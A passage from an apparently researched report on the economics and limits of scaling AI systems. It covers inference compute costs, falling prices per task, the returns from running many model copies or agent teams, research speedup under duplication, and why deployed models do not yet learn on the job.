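The gains from extra reasoning also depend on the task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent attempted five programming tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. On one task, working from the original bug report, it succeeded 47 percent of the time at low effort and 99 percent at high effort. But it succeeded 99.6 percent of the time with a more structured description of the same task, so better instructions worked as well as more reasoning. On three of the other four tasks, it nearly always succeeded at every setting, so extra reasoning could improve little.

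In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing longer reasoning with more training. Each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in compute for a model's main stage of training. By this rule, a model using 10,000 times as much inference compute per task would perform like one trained with about 630 times as much compute. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the rule, because it hides differences between tasks and the shift of costs from training to everyday use. Many methods of using extra inference compute also stop helping beyond some point. He expects the largest gains on problems that people solve methodically or over a long time, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

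Unlike the size of a training run, the amount of reasoning can vary with the problem. A company can use 1,000 times the usual computing power on one difficult proof and nothing extra on the next question. Extra reasoning either slows the answer or leaves fewer copies for other work. If a copy reasons 100 times as long, an answer that took one minute takes an hour and 40 minutes. If 100 copies attempt the problem at the same time and the company picks the best answer, the user still waits about a minute, but those copies can't work on anything else.

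### Ord's argument that the first systems may be few and expensive

Ord used this trade-off to question the idea that human-level AI would immediately arrive in millions of copies. If a system reaches human level through a larger training run, the developer uses most of the extra compute once, and the training chips can then run a very large workforce. If it reaches that level by using 100 times as much inference compute, every task needs the extra compute, so the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. In the earlier example, a workforce of 1.85 million human-equivalents would shrink to 18,500.

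The chips might still run just as many copies, but each copy would take 100 times as long to finish a task. The amount of finished work, which is what matters for the economy, would be a hundredth as large.

The work would also cost more, because each tenfold increase in inference compute could raise the cost of a task by up to ten times. Earlier trends suggested that the first human-level systems would cost much less than human labour, so developers could run them at a large profit, rent more chips and run more copies. Ord thinks the first systems might instead cost more than the people who could do the same work. Safety researchers would then have time to study them, and developers could demonstrate them to world leaders, before they transformed the economy. Ord restated the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

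In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord then looked for signs that this was already happening. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. That length has grown exponentially for years, and Ord asked whether the cost of the work had risen with it. He found moderate evidence that the best agents were becoming more expensive per hour that the task would take a human.

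Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. It points out that a longer task costs more whether a person or an AI does it. An agent that spends ten times as much on a job that would take a person ten times as long is no worse value than before. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the agent's cost has risen as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task.

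By that standard, Redwood Research found no increase in cost across successive leading models, each measured at its own time horizon. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis counted only work that cost at most 1/32 as much as a person's. If that continues, agents could become able to do long tasks without first becoming expensive, at least in software. These results are weaker evidence about work where developers can't train a model on automatically checked answers and may have to rely on longer reasoning instead.

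### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that hard tasks often need many steps and that the cost per use can be significant at first, but it argues that this cost will fall sooner than Ord suggests, because the price of reaching a given level of ability drops quickly.

Some of the fall comes from cheaper tokens. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one, and engineers keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning. This is especially important because it can make an expensive way of solving problems cheap.

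Ord describes a similar process in AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. For every move, the program searched through possible continuations, running its neural network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, which made its first guesses better, and repeated the process with the improved network. In this way, training replaced some of the work that the program had previously done on every move.

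Models can also learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much. The price per token therefore rose even though the work became cheaper.

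Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given ability was falling "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

Ord had also argued that reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for longer reasoning. In OpenAI's o1 announcement, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considered this evidence thin because the chart had few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and because OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was still a small part of the training bill. Other research suggests that a better training method can more than double the slope.

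The reply undermines any forecast that assumes human-level AI would remain scarce for long, but it doesn't refute Ord's claim about the first systems. A task that costs $50,000 today is too expensive for most uses, even if it will be cheap in two years.

### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, reports the fastest price decline of the recent estimates. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For each score, they identified the cheapest model that could reach it at a given time, counting both the tokens it used and the price of each token.

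Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, describes one of their examples. OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

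According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fell fastest for abilities that only the best models had. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 66 percent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when the score was new, and by 32 percent a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. If human-level work follows the same pattern, its price will fall fastest in the period that Ord was concerned about. But part of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins, since a company with no competitors can charge extra for a new ability.

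The cost of a benchmark score may also be falling faster than the cost of useful work. Developers can train models specifically for well-known tests, and Epoch AI warned in its February reply that small, distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models may also need some minimum size to work well as general agents, in which case the fall in cost would slow.

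*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline. The researchers combined token counts with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a given score changed. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year in science, mathematics and programming, though there was little data for programming. Among all models, the decline was slower by nearly a factor of two.

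They also found that the cost of running the best models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The findings are consistent, because each year's best model does more than the previous year's. The rise still supports Ord's view of the frontier, since the questions had not become longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and programming, which may be why Redwood Research found no rise in relative costs on METR's software tasks.

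*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that the list price per token for a given capability fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The whole fall came from new models, which offered more ability at about the same price as the models they replaced. Prices did not fall measurably in the first seven months of 2026.

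Zhu's index covers models of every quality, not only the cheapest one that can do a job, and it doesn't count how many tokens a job takes. The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so the price per task and the price per token can move in opposite directions, as they did on FrontierMath. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per task, but had token counts from only one point, in the summer of 2026. The results were too uncertain to show whether the price had risen or fallen, and he withdrew the per-task finding that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper. His data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

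An older Epoch AI estimate, which put the yearly fall at between 9-fold and 900-fold, was also based on prices per token. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI advises against relying on this estimate, partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models.

### How long scarcity would last

Suppose a job costs $1,000 on the first system that can do it. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it will be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. A fixed budget will then buy 169 times as many jobs as at first. The table compares the estimates by how long the cost takes to fall 100-fold, as a measure of how long scarcity lasts.

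| Estimate | Fall per year | Price after one year | Price after two years | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | $77 | $6 | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10-fold | $100 | $10 | 2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5-fold | $200 | $40 | 2.9 years |
| Zhu, price per token only | 1.7-fold | $600 | $361 | 9 years |

A system that cost ten times as much as human labour would match its cost in half the time shown in the last column. Zhu's row shows the result if the price per token fell at his rate and the number of tokens per job stayed the same, which is unlikely for a new ability. The other estimates suggest that a 100-fold cost disadvantage would last about two to three years, though it could be closer to one year if costs fell as quickly at first as they have for other new scores.

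These are prices to customers, however. Lower profit margins don't let a developer with its own chips run more copies, and cheaper hardware helps only when the developer buys more of it. The number of tasks that its existing chips can do depends on improvements in models and software. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate these improvements by looking at models that anyone can run, where competition keeps margins low, and subtracting the fall in hardware prices. They estimated an improvement of about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for GPQA Diamond as 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

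The central estimate is that better models and software increase the work the same chips can do 3.22-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that bought no more chips would need almost four years to make up a 100-fold shortage of copies, with an interval of 2.4 to nearly 11 years. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Together, the two rates would increase the work its chips could do about 13-fold a year and end the shortage in 1.8 years, the same time it would take at Epoch AI's rate for prices.

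Not all of those chips would be available to run the system, because some would be needed for training. Developers have cut inference compute partly by using more training compute, either through distillation or by training small models for longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. A developer with a human-level system would also want chips to train a better one, which would take a lot of compute to run at first if recent trends continued.

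## What extra copies add

Running a thousand copies of a model doesn't automatically get a thousand times as much done, because a person or program has to split the job, hand out the parts, check the results and combine them. The simplest arrangement avoids most of this by giving every copy the same problem and keeping an answer that works.

### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

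1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent with ten attempts, 63 percent with 100 and 95 percent with 300. The model therefore becomes fairly reliable with about 300 times the compute.

The formula gives only the chance that at least one of the 300 answers is correct. Someone still has to find it, and even a checker that makes few mistakes can accept too many wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10 are right and 990 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones will accept 10 right answers and about 10 wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random has about a 50 percent chance of being right. More attempts don't improve those odds, because the numbers of right and wrong answers that pass the check grow in proportion. For 99 percent of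 the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers.

Some fields have good automated checkers. A program can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, and tests can catch many errors in software, though software can pass its tests and still be wrong. Nothing comparable exists for a business strategy or a research plan, where it may take years to find out whether an idea was good.

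When there is no direct way to check an answer, a company can let the copies vote. If 101 copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each copy has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Voting makes a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right, but does little to help with a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts.

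### Copies that fail alike

Both calculations assume that copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies with the same parameters. Suppose a model averages a 1 percent success rate on a set of hard problems. If its chance is 1 percent on every problem, 300 attempts at each will solve 95 percent of them. But if it has a 10 percent chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, 300 attempts at each will solve only that tenth, and 300,000 will solve no more. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it how much repetition would help.

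Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of more than 350 models, found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

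Models' responses vary little even on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a model asked the same thing repeatedly tends to give similar responses, and that different models' responses also closely resemble each other. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most were variations on two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver.

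This matters for research, where a group benefits from having members who disagree. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He argues that copies of a leading model would have highly correlated biases even if each were as clever as Einstein. The copies also don't yet learn from their work, so they don't develop different expertise. But he expects this weakness to be temporary. Developers can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain, so they should eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than human ones.

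Because copies share errors, a copy that checks another's work may well miss the other's mistakes. Tests, measurements and proof-checking programs don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the model's judgement.

### Dividing a job among agents

In most jobs, a group of copies has to divide the work rather than repeatedly attempt a single problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when dividing the work helps. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on each of six sets of tasks: searching the web, analysing companies' finances, planning in a game, doing office work, fixing software and operating a computer through text commands. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents talked directly to one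 another. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct conversation.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of task, team and model, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so any difference should come from how the agents were organised.

The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On web search, agents that talked to one another scored 9.2 percent higher. On game planning, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Agents can study a company's sales and debts separately, but each step in a plan constrains the next, so agents working on different parts can easily make conflicting choices.

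Part of the loss comes from splitting a fixed token budget, which leaves each agent fewer tokens for its own work. The effect was worst on tasks that needed many tools. Agents also have to summarise what they know for each other, while a single agent can see its whole history. Kim and colleagues contrast this with short programming problems, where earlier research found that adding agents steadily improved results because voting removed individual errors. In longer work, agents understand the situation differently, and a mistake by one can mislead the others.

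Agents that worked separately, with nobody reviewing their results, amplified errors 17.2-fold by the researchers' measure, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. This is partly because a stronger agent has less room to improve. An agent that succeeds on 45 percent of tasks can improve at most 2.2-fold, while one that succeeds on 10 percent can improve tenfold. The pattern suggests that better models will need teams less for today's tasks. Teams may still be useful, though, because people will also give better models harder tasks.

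The study is more useful for choosing a team's arrangement than for predicting how well the team will perform. Its statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, but it identified the best of the five arrangements for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing.

Unlike in this experiment, a company with spare chips can give every agent a full budget, which would remove one disadvantage of working in a team. But the agents would still have to communicate and check each other's work, and the company could instead use the extra budget to let a single agent reason for longer.

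Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which observed that adding people to a late project can make it later. The agents, all running the Kimi K2 model, built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell and then rose, with the lowest point at around eight agents for most of the applications.

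The researchers call this the most efficient size, but their measure doesn't show that it is. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent has less to do. Total tokens rose with every increase in the number of agents, so a single agent always used the fewest, and this part of the study didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications. The rise in tokens per agent beyond eight agents is more informative, because it suggests that each agent was putting more effort into coordination even as its share of the job shrank.

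One reason is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for 8 agents, 496 for 32 and nearly 50 million for 10,000. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. It produced work of competitive quality using about as many tokens as other systems, but took longer. A coordinator reduces the number of conversations but can become a bottleneck, which is a drawback if the agents were added to finish sooner.

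### From code to finished software

A job that divides well can use many agents at once. In the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, about 50 agent workflows and one supervising engineer handled 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. An engineer working 12 hours a day would have had less than a second to read each line, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

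A port is close to an ideal job for parallel agents. The existing program defines what most parts of the new one should do, so agents can work on separate parts without first agreeing on a design. They can also compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. The 11 days therefore show how fast agents can work when people have already settled most of the design, but they are a poor guide to how fast the same agents could invent a program like Bun.

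In software development more broadly, much of the extra activity never reaches a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Taken at face value, these figures fit Amdahl's law if coding made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release and nothing else became faster. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, reviewing and testing code, and fixing what breaks.

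This interpretation is rough because 180 percent is the largest increase they found and releases differ in size. Their study also measured people working with AI, not large groups of agents working alone. If agents took over reviewing and testing as well, releases might catch up with coding. Until then, a company that adds agents only to write code will mostly lengthen the queue for the other steps before release.

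### How much faster research goes with more researchers

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress rely on extra copies mainly for research, which is harder to divide than a port. Trammell points out that a society with twice as many workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many ordinary goods by repeating what it already does. But two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one.

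Economists often represent this with a simple formula, in which N is the number of researchers:

pace of progress ∝ N<sup>λ</sup>

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress 1.41 times as fast, and if it is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

| Increase in researchers | Pace if λ = 0.3 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.7 |
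|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 1,000 times | 8 times | 32 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 63 times | 1,000 times | 16,000 times |

A λ well below 1 makes the exact number of copies less important. The estimates for the 15-trillion-token example ranged from 2,100 to 1.85 million workers, an almost 900-fold difference. At λ = 0.5, that range produces only a 30-fold difference in the pace of research.

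Extra speed avoids this penalty because it adds no researchers who might duplicate each other's work. A group that thinks 30 times as fast does 30 times as much thinking in a day, whereas at λ = 0.5 a group with 30 times as many members gets the benefit of only 5.5 times as much. Experiments that take a fixed time can hold up both groups.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve their own software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The report illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish them in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting faster if each takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last,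 but if each takes three times as many, they gradually slow down, taking 2 months, then 3, then 4.5.

The example assumes that two copies write twice as many useful papers as one. At λ = 0.5 they would write only 1.41 times as many. In the version where progress accelerates, it would then slow down instead, with each doubling taking about 6 percent longer than the last.

Forethought's main model is less sensitive to λ than this example. Forethought estimates the returns to research from past growth in AI software and in the number of human researchers, who already duplicated some of each other's work. Allowing for duplication moves both the accelerating and the slowing scenarios closer to steady exponential growth, but doesn't turn one into the other. Forethought also expects AI researchers to repeat each other's work less than people do, because they can share databases and be copied with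 everything in their memory.

### Trammell's ceiling

Under the formula, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even if λ is small. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He imagines a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test more ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first.

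He therefore proposes that the amount of useful research at any given moment is limited by either the number of researchers or the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. He calls these tools and methods parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's software for running teams of agents as an example.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, the ceiling is 10,000 and λ is 0.5. Under the simple formula, increasing the number of researchers to a million would make progress 32 times as fast. With the ceiling, it would make progress only 3.2 times as fast, and the last 990,000 researchers would add nothing until the tools improved.

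Trammell identifies two sources of such a ceiling in AI research. First, some steps in an experiment depend on earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish each one arbitrarily quickly. Second, researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and decide who should pursue which idea. Trying every possibility isn't feasible, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible settings, far more than anyone could store.

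The ceiling can rise over time, and Trammell distinguishes three cases for an AI that improves itself:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the effective amount of research labour grows, the ceiling makes no difference to the standard result.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates explosively, but later.
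- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, but growth won't keep accelerating.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right, and he still thinks a technological explosion is likely. Automation could itself raise the ceiling considerably, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. But he thinks this would be a single large jump, after which a fast-growing population of copies could reach the new ceiling too.

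History is a poor guide to the limit on what extra copies can add. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, past growth shows how research responds when people are scarce, and automation would remove that scarcity.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This could provide better evidence than a count of tokens per agent because it would measure what the group achieves. Researchers could see when extra agents begin mainly to duplicate work, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far that point moves. The result might still overstate how much extra agents would help with leading models,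 whose training experiments take longer and cost far more than NanoGPT's.

### The case for a large speedup

Some people doubt that a huge automated workforce would speed up AI research much. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask them to consider how much a company would lose if its workforce became smaller and slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing:

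| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | nobody above today's median | similar to a leading AI company | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so it does 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, AutomatedCorp should be at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, because the step between them is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times.

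The two steps might differ, because a week is an awkwardly short time for any project, and losing a company's best people may hurt more than gaining thousands like them would help. Greenblatt replies by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do. To them, our research companies would look like AutomatedCorp, and they could give the same reasons for doubting that we would be much faster. He sees no reason to think our position differs from theirs unless we have specific evidence that the benefits of better labour end at about the human level.

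A weakness of the comparison is that companies adapt to the staff and chips they have. SlowCorp would have far more computing per researcher than NormalCorp but only a week to use it, and its methods would not be designed for either condition. A company that had always worked that way would have automated more of its experiments and would probably do better. People who imagine SlowCorp as an ordinary company that has suddenly lost most of its staff and time will overestimate how much it loses, and therefore how much AutomatedCorp gains. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so labour and chips must be useful in more than one narrow ratio. But that growth took over a decade, which gave researchers time to adjust.

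In Greenblatt's argument, extra copies account for surprisingly little of the expected gain in research speed. To allow for crowding, he sets λ at 0.7 for the increase from 800 to 4,000 employees and at 0.3 for the increase from 4,000 to 200,000. The 50-fold increase then speeds up research by a factor of 3.2, about as much as the fivefold increase before it. Most of the gain has to come from the AIs' speed and ability, so a low ceiling on the number of useful researchers would weaken his case less than it would weaken a forecast based on headcount alone.

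He also assumes that developers have solved the lack of diversity among copies. If they haven't, 200,000 copies, each as good as the best human researcher, could still miss ideas that a much smaller group of humans would find.

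## Why copies do not yet learn on the job

A current model's parameters normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. Two hundred thousand copies could therefore spend a year in different jobs without developing the varied expertise that the same number of employees would. A new copy starts without anything that earlier copies worked out, unless they or their users saved notes for it.

Chatbots that remember their users store facts from earlier chats in a separate database and look them up like an attached file, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer. This can look like learning on the job, but the model's parameters don't change, even when a user praises an answer. Developers update the parameters centrally, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the usual interval as weeks to months.

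Continual learning here means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Notes that make later copies better at a job count, although some writers use the term only for changes to the model's parameters.

### Patel's case that this keeps models from replacing workers

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks this gap is a large part of why companies get so little humanlike work out of language models. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these short, self-contained language tasks. His human editors became very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, but he found no way to give a model lasting feedback of that kind.

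Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written instructions. Models improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model made better suggestions for the next paragraph, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summarising the session preserves only part of what the model learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an optimisation that it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it.

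Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that companies could still automate such work within five years by collecting data on each task. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel answers with the example of a biologist who must judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job involves hundreds of such judgements, so training a model separately for each one would cost more than it saved.

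This argument rests heavily on one person's experience with the models of 2025, in work where taste matters a lot. Ryan Greenblatt replied to the June essay that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy. He also thought the obstacle was usually something else. In software engineering, agents could not yet match a person given three hours, mostly because they were confused or bad at acting on their own.

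### Why a few experiences are hard to learn from

Training adjusts parameters to reduce errors on the examples at hand, but the model uses the same parameters for every other task. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and answers with ax + by. With both parameters equal to 1, it correctly answers 2 for x = 1 and y = 1. A new example requires the answer 3 for x = 1 and y = 0, where the model currently answers 1. Training on this example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect on the answer when y = 0. The model now gets the new example right but answers 4 on the old one. Training on both examples together would have found a = 3 and b = −1, which fits both.

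Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for updating models from their deployment experience, cites evidence that it also occurs in large language models and gets worse as they grow. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples, or text the model generates itself, with the new ones. It works for the same reason as in the example, but a general-purpose model has far more abilities than anyone can list and rehearse. Changing the parameters as little as possible also protects old knowledge, but it limits how much the model learns. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes this as a balance between stability and plasticity.

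A job also supplies very little data compared with training. Patel observes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while a model needs something like that even after its main training. Models learn much faster from what is in their context. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he compares how much each kind of learning stores per token. Llama 3 70B keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. Its 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, were trained on 15 trillion tokens, so they store 0.075 bits per training token, about 35 million times less. Context can therefore preserve the details of a single conversation, while training retains mostly what recurs across many texts.

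Even a method that solved both problems would face practical objections. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy, deliberate data poisoning, and the need to test each change and undo bad ones. Running separate parameters for every customer would also be expensive, because chips serve many users cheaply only when those users share one set of parameters.

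### A thousand copies in one firm

Suppose a firm has 10,000 things worth learning, such as which supplier is unreliable or how the finance director likes a forecast laid out. It runs 1,000 copies for 100 hours each, and each copy encounters 200 of these lessons at random. The probability that a copy misses any given lesson is 0.98. The probability that all of them miss it is 0.98<sup>1000</sup>, or about two in a billion, so together they almost certainly encounter all 10,000 lessons, each about 20 times.

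How many of these lessons a new copy knows depends on what the firm keeps. Assume that half the lessons can be usefully written down, at 100 tokens each, and that training on all the experience would preserve 90 percent of the lessons.

| What the firm keeps | Lessons available to a new copy | What it takes to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | finding them again |
| Shared notes | 5,000 | reading 500,000 tokens, or searching for the right note |
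| One merged set of parameters | 9,000 | nothing extra |

The shares are invented, and the order could change. If merging damaged the model's older abilities, the firm would be better off with the notes.

The main obstacle to merging is that ordinary training on a transcript teaches a model to reproduce the transcript, when the firm wants it to learn the few lessons the transcript contains. Computing power is a lesser obstacle. A copy that writes 60 tokens a second for 100 hours produces 21.6 million tokens, so the whole group produces 21.6 billion. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on that text once would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or around 9,000 hours on one H100 at the efficiency assumed earlier for training. At $2 an hour, that would cost $18,000. Including what the copies read would cost more, but probably not enough to put off a large firm.

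Pooling lessons within one firm also has diminishing returns. The first 100 copies would encounter 87 percent of the lessons, and the next 100 would bring this to 98 percent, leaving only about 2 percent for the other 800 to add. Those 800 would contribute more if they worked in different firms or did different jobs.

### What pooled learning would make possible

A thousand people hired for the same 100 hours would together also encounter all 10,000 lessons, but each person would know only about 200, plus whatever colleagues had time to explain. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues that digital systems avoid this limit. Each copy processes different data and calculates a change to every parameter. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so they remain identical and each learns from all the data.

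Clusters of chips already do this during training, and Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. The shared notes in the example contain at most about 8.5 million bits, at 17 bits per token. This comparison overstates the advantage of averaging, since most of those trillion bits carry little useful information. Averaging also works best when the copies start from the same parameters and haven't drifted far apart.

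In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a central model that runs a company, sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. It could do this through summaries, shared internal representations or targeted changes to its parameters. No human manager can take in everything that 200,000 employees see. Patel was only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work. But he thinks a widely deployed model that learned this way might quickly become a superintelligence without better algorithms, because it would in effect be learning every job in the world. In this report's terms, that would be a collective advantage that adds breadth and perhaps quality.

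Greenblatt notes that this could take much longer if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computing. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10<sup>27</sup> soon, over 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as much per example as the best people, with computing similar to a brain's, those runs would already be enough to produce vastly superhuman systems. He therefore expects AI to keep learning less efficiently than people for some time, or to need more computing per example.

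### Keeping lessons as text

The simplest way to preserve a model's experience is to keep the session open, since models can learn a lot from a long context. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could use a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, to translate into it about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

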